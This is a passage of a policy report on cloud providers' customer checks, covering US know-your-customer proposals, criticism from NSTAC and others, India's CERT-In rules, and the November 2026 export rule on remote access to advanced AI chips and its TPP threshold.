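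Some of the differences between training and inference have become less clear since 2023. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Producing the answers is inference, so a training run can include a lot of inference. That traffic may still stay inside the cluster instead of going to thousands of users, which would help a provider recognise the run as training. Training methods that need less communication between chips also make heavy communication a less reliable sign of training.

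A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. Heim and Egan suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the names that appear on two lists without revealing the others. Two providers could then discover that the same customer is close to the threshold at both. This works only if the customer uses the same identity at both, so it depends on reliable identity checks.

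These signs help much less with small-scale misuse. A single GPU exchanges little data with other machines whether it is guessing passwords or rendering a film. Diagnostic tools can show what type of program a chip is running, which might distinguish the two, but using them is more intrusive than reading a bill. Even a perfect test for whether a customer is training a model would not reveal the model's purpose, because a model for designing medicines and one for designing poisons could produce the same traffic.

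### Stolen accounts

Checks on new customers do not apply to an attacker who takes over an existing customer's account or server. The provider has already verified that customer, which may be an honest business that has paid its bills for years.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) gives recent figures on how attackers got into customers' systems on its platform:

| Way in | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
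|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing login protection | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Flaws in software that customers run | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Mistakes in how customers set up their systems | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Sensitive controls left open to the internet | 11.8% | 4.9% |

Google Cloud thinks its stronger default settings and login protection may have pushed attackers towards exploiting software flaws. The figures cover only some of the activity it observed, and a fall in one method's share of break-ins does not prove that the number of break-ins using that method fell.

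The report also includes cases that Google's security company Mandiant handled across several cloud platforms and online software services in the second half of 2025. Attackers got in through identity problems in 83% of them, a broad category that includes phishing (31% of all cases), abuse of trusted outside companies (21%), stolen credentials (21%) and malicious insiders (7%). Software flaws accounted for 2%, compared with 44.5% in the Google Cloud data. The two sets of figures cover different customers and incidents, so neither is a reliable estimate for cloud computing as a whole.

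These figures also leave out criminals who open their own accounts, so they do not show what share of all cloud abuse comes from stolen accounts. Most attackers in Mandiant's cases wanted the victim's data, and only 5% of cases involved hijacking cloud resources to support attacks on others. The figures show that attackers have several ways to avoid sign-up checks, but not how often they use the capacity to attack others.

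Stolen access can remain useful for years. In one case from late 2025, attackers used Amazon access keys that had probably leaked in 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that criminals also trade in dormant accounts, whose owners are less likely to notice a thief. NiceHash's 2023 terms addressed this risk by allowing the company to lock an account after six months without a login and require an identity check to reopen it. Honest customers who return after a long break must go through the same check.

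Low starting quotas can make established accounts more attractive to thieves. A new account may be unable to rent any GPUs, while a company that has paid its bills for years may be able to rent hundreds. Providers can reduce this risk by requiring a second proof of identity at login and confirmation before unusually large orders. Neither measure helps much if an attacker takes over a server that is already running.

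Detection also has to be fast. Google Cloud saw attackers install cryptocurrency-mining software within about 48 hours of the public announcement of a serious flaw in a widely used web-software package. The account's owner would learn of the mining far too late from a monthly bill, but the provider could detect it within hours by running software that looks for it.

### Resellers

A reseller's customers may also escape the provider's checks. The provider can identify the reseller, screen its owners and confirm its payments without learning who uses the servers. This was usually the case for the hosting companies whose servers MaxiDed resold.

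Resale also makes monitoring harder. A sudden order for 50 servers would stand out on a small business's account, but a reseller may place such orders every day. The reseller's bill combines many customers' use, so the provider cannot compare a customer's activity with their past behaviour. The provider can still watch the traffic from each server and trace a complaint to the reseller.

The provider then has to decide how much to shut down. It can suspend only the server that caused the complaint, but the reseller can then give the same customer another one, and suspending the reseller's whole account cuts off every honest customer who depends on it. A rule like Akamai's allows a middle course, because the provider can consider how well the reseller prevents and removes abuse. But the provider has to rely largely on what the reseller says about its own checks, unless it can inspect the records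 or require the reseller to pass on its customers' identities.

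## What identity checks have governments asked of cloud companies?

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary, so an attacker can look for a provider that skips them. Since 2021 the US government has planned to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. It published a detailed proposal in 2024 but has apparently not turned it into a binding rule.

### Executive Order 13984

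President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) connects the order with the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia entered US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services.

The order *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021) describes how foreign attackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, then move to new servers and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain records through legal process. It adds that foreign resellers make these attackers even harder to trace.

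The order was meant to deter attackers and to help investigators trace them afterwards. An attacker could rent a server, steal a company's files and abandon the account within three days. The company might not notice for three weeks, and investigators might not get the provider's records for another month. If the provider asked only for an email address, those records may not identify the attacker. A passport check would give investigators a name to start from, although the passport may be stolen.

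The order gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to propose rules for cloud companies, but did not bind the companies directly. The rules would require providers to record a foreign customer's name, address, national identification number, contact details and source of payment. Providers would also record the internet address, date and time whenever someone used or managed the account.

The Commerce Department took three years to propose a rule under Trump's order. It first asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, which showed that providers did not all collect the same customer data, although most required an email address and a payment method. According to Allison and Triolo, the effort stalled early in Joe Biden's presidency after industry objected. Biden nevertheless kept the order, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes in *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters Work Underway*.

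### Who the 2024 proposal would cover

In October 2023 Biden signed an order on AI that called for two more duties, one concerning foreign resellers and one concerning foreign customers who train large AI models. Commerce then proposed a single rule to carry out both presidents' orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

The proposal would apply to any American person or company that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), even as a free trial. Commerce interpreted IaaS broadly to include content delivery networks, proxy services that relay traffic, and services that translate website names into internet addresses, but not the sale of those names. American resellers and the foreign branches of US companies would count as providers, but separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries would not.

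The definition depends on whether customers can run software they choose. On a literal reading, it would cover an American GPU marketplace and perhaps individual Americans who rent out machines there. It would probably not cover a hash-power marketplace, because the buyer never runs software on the owner's machine. The proposal would therefore do little about the majority attacks described earlier.

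### What providers would collect and verify

Each provider would need a written customer identification programme. For every customer, it would have to collect at least:

- a name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account.

Commerce dropped the national identification number, which it judged burdensome and unnecessary.

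The proposal would require providers to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. It defines a beneficial owner as a person who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. Suppose a Brazilian company opens an account, and one Brazilian owns 80% of the company and another owns 20%. The provider would have to verify the company and the larger owner, but not the smaller owner unless that person had substantial control.

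Providers could check identity using documents or other evidence, as long as their methods suited their risks and gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would also have to decide in advance what to do when a check failed, such as refusing the account or allowing some access under closer monitoring while they tried again. Honest customers who failed a check would need a way to correct the mistake.

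The provider would keep records of the evidence, the checks and any discrepancies for two years after the account was closed or last used. Only people who needed the records for their work could see them. Commerce also asked whether providers should request fresh details when a foreign person returns to an account after more than two years. This could help curb the trade in dormant accounts described earlier.

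Every year, providers would update their programmes, certify that they complied with the rule and report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties. Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

### Resellers, exemptions and powers to cut off access

A US provider could do business only with foreign resellers that ran identification programmes of the same standard. If Commerce asked for a reseller's programme, the provider would have ten days to supply a copy. If evidence showed that a reseller had no adequate programme, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. It would also have to report malicious activity and close the accounts involved.

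This would address the weakness described in the previous section, where a provider knows the reseller but not the people using its servers. But the provider would still depend on a foreign company to do the checks, and might not learn that they were poor until after an attack.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification requirements by showing that it followed good security practices to deter abuse. Commerce had not decided what those practices were. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group asked for clearer guidance on the exemption. The details matter because a large cloud company with advanced monitoring might qualify easily, while a small host without it would have to check identities.

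Commerce could also use two "special measures" to restrict or forbid accounts. One would apply to a foreign person or company with a pattern of misusing American servers or supplying them to attackers. The other would apply to a whole country where a significant number of people did either. Commerce would first have to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. A country-wide ban could cut off thousands of honest customers to stop a few attackers, who might already be hiding their location.

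Finally, providers would have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws. The report would identify the customer and the training run. Foreign resellers would have to send the same information through their US provider. Commerce left the technical threshold for a later decision. The i2Coalition wanted to let providers rely on customers' own statements about their models, which would be easier for providers but would let a dishonest customer avoid being reported.

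### Is the proposal still alive?

The comment period for the Department of Commerce's proposed rule ended on 29 April 2024. Allison and Triolo expected a final rule before the end of that year, but in March 2025 AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

That month, Trump (2025) extended by a year the national emergency that Executive Order 13984 depends on. His notice listed the 2021 order among the measures taken under that emergency and noted that he had revoked Biden's AI order. The plan to verify foreign customers therefore kept its original basis, but the order that had called for a duty to report AI training was no longer in force. The position of resellers is less clear, because the 2021 order also mentions people who sublet servers.

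The proposal still appears to be pending, though the evidence for 2026 is weak. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* described the final rule as still to come, but VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has an interest in companies expecting the rule. Without a final rule, Commerce cannot use the special measures either, because Trump's order requires it to wait until 180 days after the identity rules are final.

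Commerce has done more to regulate AI chips. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on the remote use of advanced chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The next section covers this rule, which does not require identity checks for customers who rent ordinary servers.

### Would attackers simply give a false identity?

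The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) made the most detailed criticism. In a working draft of *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), it concluded that the identity checks in the 2021 order were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers.

The committee had an interest in the outcome, since executives from Amazon and Broadcom led the study and employees of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Cloudflare took part. It also heard from the FBI, the Justice Department, the Treasury and outside experts. Much of the report records these speakers' opinions rather than measurements.

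NSTAC's main objection was that the most dangerous attackers are also the best at avoiding identity checks. They can take over an honest customer's server, or use an American telephone number, postal address and internet connection to look like a US customer. ITIF, a technology think tank, added stolen payment details, chains of shell companies and verified accounts bought from criminals in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It wanted regulators to assume, when writing any rule, that the worst offenders would adapt to it.

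Identity checks can still deter some attackers, because they add the price of a false identity to the cost of setting up an account. A foreign intelligence service could easily afford that, so the checks should deter petty criminals more than the state-backed attackers who worry the government most.

The 2024 proposal is easier to avoid because it requires identity checks only for foreign customers. An attacker who convinces the provider that they are American does not have to pass the check. NSTAC found that companies could not quickly and accurately tell foreign customers from domestic ones, and warned that stricter rules for foreigners would give attackers another reason to pose as Americans. Verifying everyone would close this gap, but it would go beyond the 2021 order and impose the check on millions more honest people.

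Security entrepreneur Bryson Bort, who supports identity checks, described them in The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* as an extra step that does not solve the whole problem. A senior Biden administration official argued that responsible companies in most industries know their customers, especially when those customers could misuse the service.

False details can also help investigators. If one payment account has paid for 12 servers under 12 names, investigators can use it to connect attacks that otherwise look unrelated. Some officials told NSTAC that standard records would improve threat monitoring. But another official said the government had no data on whether the requirement would be useful, and that the most valuable information varies by case.

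### The burden on small firms and honest customers

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 US firms. The lower figure is the number of main providers, and the upper one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services. About 99% of all these resellers have 500 or fewer employees.

The US Department of Commerce estimates that an operations manager would need about two weeks to develop an identification programme and between half a week and two weeks for each update. Teaching foreign resellers about the rule would take about three more weeks. These estimates do not include the time needed to check each new customer.

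Such fixed costs burden small firms most. A programme that costs $20,000 works out at $20 per customer for a host with 1,000 customers and two cents per customer for a company with a million. The proposal would let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme, which should reduce the cost of writing one, but resellers would still have to check their own customers.

NSTAC also reported that small and medium-sized providers often lack basic tools for preventing fraud and account theft. A small host that can afford only one improvement may prevent more abuse by buying those tools than by collecting passports, which would not stop account theft.

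Honest customers could lose access too. People living under authoritarian governments may avoid American servers for fear that their own security services will obtain the records. The proposed appeals process would help someone whose documents the provider wrongly rejected, but not someone who is afraid to hand them over.

### Privacy and the risk of driving customers abroad

NSTAC warned that compulsory identity checks could increase demand for stolen identities and expose more personal information when a provider is hacked. Commerce's decision to drop national identification numbers reduces this risk, as do the limits on access to identity records, but thieves could still use the names, addresses, telephone numbers and payment details.

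Foreign governments may also object to the checks. Speakers told NSTAC that Europeans could see them as a new American surveillance programme that discriminated against Europeans. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron about privacy, trade secrets and American dominance. Providers would normally keep ordinary identity records unless investigators obtained them, but the reports on AI training would go straight to the US government, so the concern about trade secrets applies mainly to those reports.

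Customers who dislike the checks could move to foreign providers. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the roughly $180 billion worldwide IaaS market, according to Allison and Triolo, so even a small shift would be expensive for them. NSTAC feared that Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei would benefit most.

Attackers who move lose the advantage of traffic that appears to come from inside the United States, but they may choose a host that refuses to cooperate with American investigators. NSTAC noted that such a move would hinder agencies that rely on US legal process, while agencies that collect intelligence abroad might face different difficulties and opportunities.

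Allison and Triolo suggest an international agreement under which AI developers report to their own governments, which share selected information. This would reduce the fear of American surveillance and leave fewer places where developers could avoid the rules, but it would be slow to negotiate and would need China's participation to work well. It would also cover large AI developers, not people who rent a few servers for a day.

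### Cheaper alternatives

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) wanted the government and companies to agree on the best ways to prevent abuse before the Commerce Department required anyone to collect identity data. Providers that adopted those practices could then earn an exemption. NSTAC thought this would encourage measures that work better than identity checks. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly recommends a consortium of providers.

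Mark Montgomery, who had directed a US commission on cybersecurity, told The Record that NSTAC's report was disappointing and made him wonder whether anyone in the industry wanted higher standards. His suspicion is understandable, since voluntary practices leave out the hosts that profit from abuse. An exemption from the identity rule would at least give companies a reason to adopt good practices, but only if the rule, which is still a proposal, is finalized.

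### What the comparison with banks can show

Some officials see banks' know-your-customer rules as a model for cloud companies, but the two industries' work differs in ways that affect how useful identity checks are.

A bank handles the money it is supposed to monitor, and a strange payment can itself be evidence of a crime, whereas a cloud company often cannot tell a customer's purpose from what it observes. NSTAC also pointed out that people open cloud accounts much faster than bank accounts. A two-day delay may be acceptable to someone opening a savings account but not to a business whose website needs more servers immediately.

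Criminals can avoid a purely American cloud rule more easily than they can avoid bank checks. Many countries require banks to check customers, so moving money abroad does not necessarily avoid a check. Banks also have legal protection when they report suspicions. NSTAC found that cloud companies had narrower protection for sharing information about threats, and that it did not override foreign privacy law. The companies also had little protection if they cut off an innocent customer by mistake.

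The cost of identity checks in banking is clearer than their benefit. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity official in the Obama administration, told The Record that the rules introduced after the 11 September 2001 attacks had cost the financial industry billions of dollars. He thought a similar expense might be justified for cloud computing, but asked whether another method could identify malicious accounts more cheaply and with less personal data. Some representatives of the financial industry told NSTAC that their checks were of limited use. The committee could not obtain any data or studies comparing the two industries.

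The missing figures could show whether identity checks are worth their cost. Suppose that checking a million foreign customers costs $5 each, and that one customer in 10,000 is an attacker who does $200,000 of damage. The checks would cost $5 million and would have to stop at least 25 of the 100 attackers to break even. If they stopped only ten, they would cost $3 million more than they saved. Attackers who move to another provider do not count as stopped. NSTAC found that nobody had properly documented how common such abuse was, so neither side can do this calculation with real numbers.

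### Identity rules outside the United States

India has gone further than the American proposal. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies, and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs) to record customers' validated names, addresses and telephone numbers. They must also record who owns a business customer and why it wants the service, and keep the information for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rules cover Indian and foreign customers alike, so an attacker cannot avoid them by posing as an Indian.

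Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and Surfshark, responded by removing their servers from India. This supports the prediction that strict rules drive some services abroad, although VPN companies had more reason to leave than ordinary cloud companies because they sell privacy. Their departure does not show whether attacks from Indian servers became less common.

One company told NSTAC about a similar experience in an unnamed country, where identity rules had significantly affected its business because customers did not want to provide the extra information. The report does not say how many were honest customers protecting their privacy and how many had something to hide.

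## What checks apply to customers who rent advanced AI chips?

The United States has not yet required its cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but since November 2026 it has restricted who can rent large numbers of advanced AI chips in other countries. Identity checks are meant to expose customers who conceal who they are. The chip rule mainly affects companies that providers can already identify, and it limits how much computing power those companies can use.

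### Why export law did not cover rental

US export controls apply when someone ships or transfers goods, software or technology. Since October 2022, they have increasingly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. But renting a chip does not move it. When a company in Shenzhen rents a chip in Singapore, it sends data to the chip and gets results back over the internet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Department of Commerce, did not restrict most rentals. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014. Both opinions came years before the controls on AI chips. In May 2025 the bureau warned that a provider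 might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training remained unrestricted.

Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud made the gap widely known. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported in August 2024 that the university had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), through a Chinese intermediary, on an Amazon Web Services account with access to NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips. US law barred NVIDIA from selling either chip to China without a licence. Baptista found the purchase in public tender documents, in which at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws.

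At $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, $28,000 would rent eight H100s for about a month, which is far too little computing to train a large model. Amazon earned a trivial sum, and no one has shown that it broke any law. Its immediate customer was the intermediary, so it may not have known who was using the chips.

Other rentals were much larger. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips and built data centres across South-east Asia. According to Garekar, such data centres could legally supply computing power to Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, until November 2026.

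### Egan and Heim's proposal

To close this gap, Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require know-your-customer checks on anyone who rented enough computing power to develop a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time. Customers below a set threshold of computing power would be exempt. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records of their use and report high-risk customers to the government.

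The government would set the threshold with the industry's help and revise it as AI developed. It would need staff who understood AI computing well enough to run and enforce the scheme. It would also have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

Egan and Heim thought controls on rental could be more precise than controls on sales. A government that bans the sale of a chip keeps it from hospitals as well as weapons laboratories. If it controlled rental, it could let a Chinese hospital use 50 chips, refuse a request for 50,000, and end the hospital's access if a weapons laboratory turned out to be using the account.

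Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which describes four roles for compute providers in AI regulation:

- As securers, they protect the models and data on their machines from theft.
- As record keepers, they record who uses large amounts of computing power and give the government information it could not easily collect itself.
- As verifiers, they check whether customers' activities match what the customers have declared or what the law allows.
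- As enforcers, they limit or end the service of customers who break the rules.

Suppose a customer tells its provider that it will use 10,000 chips to run a finished model. As a record keeper, the provider records the customer's name and chip-hours. As a verifier, it notices that the chips' activity looks like a training run and asks for an explanation. As an enforcer, it suspends the account if the customer has no good answer and the law requires a licence for such training.

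Providers have a commercial reason to invest in security because it helps attract customers. Record keeping is mostly an administrative cost. Enforcement can mean turning away one of the provider's largest accounts, so it is the role providers are least likely to take on voluntarily.

### Confidentiality, split workloads and rising efficiency

AI developers rent computing power on the understanding that the provider will not look at their work. Heim, Fist and colleagues say providers can rely mostly on the outside signs described earlier, such as billing records and network traffic. This protects the customer's code and data, but these signs can still reveal the date and size of a training run, which can also be trade secrets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so a customer may not want them to examine even this information.

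A customer can also stay under a threshold by dividing its work among several providers. Private set intersection is meant to solve this problem. Some bank customers similarly split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid triggering a report. Slow links between the providers' data centres would make training less efficient, but a developer with enough money might accept that.

Any fixed computing threshold becomes weaker as algorithms grow more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶.

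Egan and Heim expected the government to revise the threshold, but the government has reasons both to raise and to lower it. The largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold has to rise if the government wants to watch only the most advanced developers. But reaching a particular dangerous ability takes less computing power over time, so the threshold has to fall if the government is worried about that ability. A lower threshold would eventually cover many ordinary businesses.

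### California's vetoed bill

Two proposals in 2024 came close to making duties like these law. As the previous section described, the Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud companies included a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models. California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have applied to domestic customers as well.

SB 1047 covered anyone who operated a computing cluster with fast internal links and a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the calculations. If a customer used enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

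- collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records of access for seven years
- be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

The main test for a covered model was whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, so very few customers' models would have met it.

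In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to check certain customers. His main objection was to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to this requirement. He thought that focus could give the public false confidence about smaller models. SB 53, the AI safety law California adopted the following year, omits the requirement.

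### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China. It used to refuse licences for them by default, but it now considers applications case by case if they meet certain conditions. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP, the export-control measure of a chip's computing power, is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. NVIDIA's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800,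 is below both limits.

One condition requires the Chinese buyer to screen the people who use its chips remotely, because it could otherwise rent them to a military laboratory that could never get a licence of its own. This makes a Chinese company responsible for enforcing American policy on its own customers. The company has little commercial reason to screen them strictly, except that it may want to keep its chances of buying more chips, and US officials would find it hard to inspect the results.

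### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving the bureau direct power over rentals. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the bureau require licences for remote access to controlled items, as it does for exports, and penalise anyone who provides that access without a licence.

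After the House vote, Latham & Watkins (2026) noted that the bill was pending before the Senate's banking committee. In late June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the House bill and its Senate companion. The Senate does not appear to have passed either version, so the bureau has had to act under its existing powers.

### How the November 2026 rule reaches a rental

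The Bureau of Industry and Security filed a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The rule uses "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", as a recent executive order requires. An "advanced SI model" in the rule therefore means an advanced AI model, which need not be more intelligent than a human.

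The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if the shipper knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. The bureau decides each application case by case. The rule does not treat every rental as an export.

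The licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is. A data centre in Japan may need a licence to serve a company headquartered in Shanghai, but not one headquartered in Osaka.

The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. Suppose a Japanese company imports 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips stay in the same building, but the rule treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export. The rule still applies if the owner puts the chips in a foreign-made server.

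This legal route seems to leave a gap inside the United States. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but not to installing a chip in a data centre in Virginia. A Chinese company could still rent large numbers of chips there without a licence. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap by regulating remote access.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

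The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million TPP in total. The number of chips this allows is:

number of chips = 12,000,000 / TPP of one chip

NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100's top speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit calculations. That figure includes the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. TPP excludes this speedup, so the relevant figure is half as large, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by eight, the number of bits, gives a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold.

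NVIDIA's data sheet for a system with eight of the newer B200 chips lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. That is 9,000 trillion per chip, or 4,500 trillion without sparsity.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion | 36,000 | 334 |

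As chips become faster, the threshold therefore allows fewer of them but the same total computing power. However, if developers learn to train the same model with half the computation, 12 million TPP will be enough to train it in half the time.

The threshold is low compared with earlier proposals. Heim and Egan estimate that 48,000 H100s would need 60 days to complete 10²⁶ operations. At the same efficiency, 760 would need more than ten years. But a customer just below the threshold can still train a capable model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that training one of the leading open models of its time took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower links between chips. At that rate, 760 chips would take about five months.

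The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, not its total use. This is easier to apply than a limit on total use, because a provider can count the chips in a contract before signing it, while total use becomes clear only as the work proceeds. But a customer can still use a large amount of computing power in total by staying below the threshold for years.

Shenzhen University's purchase would have been far below the threshold. Eight H100s have a combined TPP of about 127,000, or 1% of the limit.

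The rule is less clear about whether a provider should combine the computing power rented by several small customers. Its introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, each is well below the threshold but together they are above it, so a cautious provider would add up their rentals.

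### Linked data centres

The threshold applies to the total computing power a customer rents across linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid it simply by splitting the chips between sites. Data centres are linked if they are connected to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose a provider rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Japan to a Chinese company. Each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 15.8 million and the provider needs a licence.

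Large cloud companies connect many of their data centres in this way. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating computing power for Chinese customers from the rest, and sees the method of adding up sites as an important subject for public comments.

A customer could still rent 500 chips from each of two unrelated providers, and each provider would stay below the threshold if their data centres are not linked. The rule also covers "indirect" access, so a provider cannot ignore a Chinese company that rents through a reseller, as Shenzhen University did, but the provider still has to find out that the company is behind the rental.

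### Who really owns the customer?

Chip exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A start-up in Singapore might belong to a Malaysian holding company owned by a firm in Shanghai. A passport check on the start-up's director would not reveal this, so the provider would have to trace the ownership through each company to the ultimate parent.

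Under US export law, a provider cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask questions about a customer. The law's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. If a new company with three employees asks to rent 2,000 chips and a Chinese bank pays the bill, the provider has good reason to ask who owns the company.

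Small providers may find these investigations difficult. Company registers in some countries do not name owners, and a customer can supply false documents or change owners after it signs. However, a provider that rents more than 700 chips to one customer has a contract worth millions of dollars a year, so it can afford a more thorough check than a host that earns $30 a month from each account.

### Deadlines and exemptions

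Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to the restricted companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The 90 days apply only to existing services, and the rest of the rule is already in force.

The bureau issued the rule before asking for comments. It is accepting them until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or how it adds up linked sites. A provider with Chinese customers therefore has to start applying for licences before it knows whether the terms will change.

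The new data-centre control exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. The bureau considers these systems less dangerous to national security. The exemption spares ordinary businesses but requires a provider to know what its customers are doing. ByteDance, for example, both recommends videos and develops large language models, and it can use the same chips for either. The outside signs described earlier can help distinguish training from inference, but they were not designed to distinguish a recommender system from a language model.

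A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the final customer, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

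### Can the United States enforce it?

The bureau calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, since Chinese companies already need a licence to receive the same chips physically. FDD Action makes the same argument for the Remote Access Security Act, calling rental a "dangerous loophole" through which foreign adversaries reach chips they are not allowed to buy. If the controls are meant to limit the training of advanced models in China, it makes little sense to ban the purchase of 10,000 chips but allow their rental.

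The bureau enforces its rules mainly by controlling future supplies. A company that runs a data centre in Malaysia may be hard to pursue in American courts, but it will probably want to buy more American chips. The bureau can refuse to license those sales, or add the company to the Entity List, a register of organisations that need special permission to receive US technology. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

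The threat of being cut off from future chip purchases is weaker against a provider that does not expect to buy again. Someone could set up a company, fill one data centre with chips, rent it to a Chinese customer through a chain of shell companies and close the business when investigators arrive. Chips earn money for several years, so the company could have made a large profit by then.

Enforcement also depends on foreign governments, and relations with Singapore, one of the most important, are strained. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and other firms, but its Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, according to Garekar. In their first response to the rule, Singapore's ministries wrote that the country did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries'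 laws. They also wanted trusted Singaporean companies to keep their access to chips.

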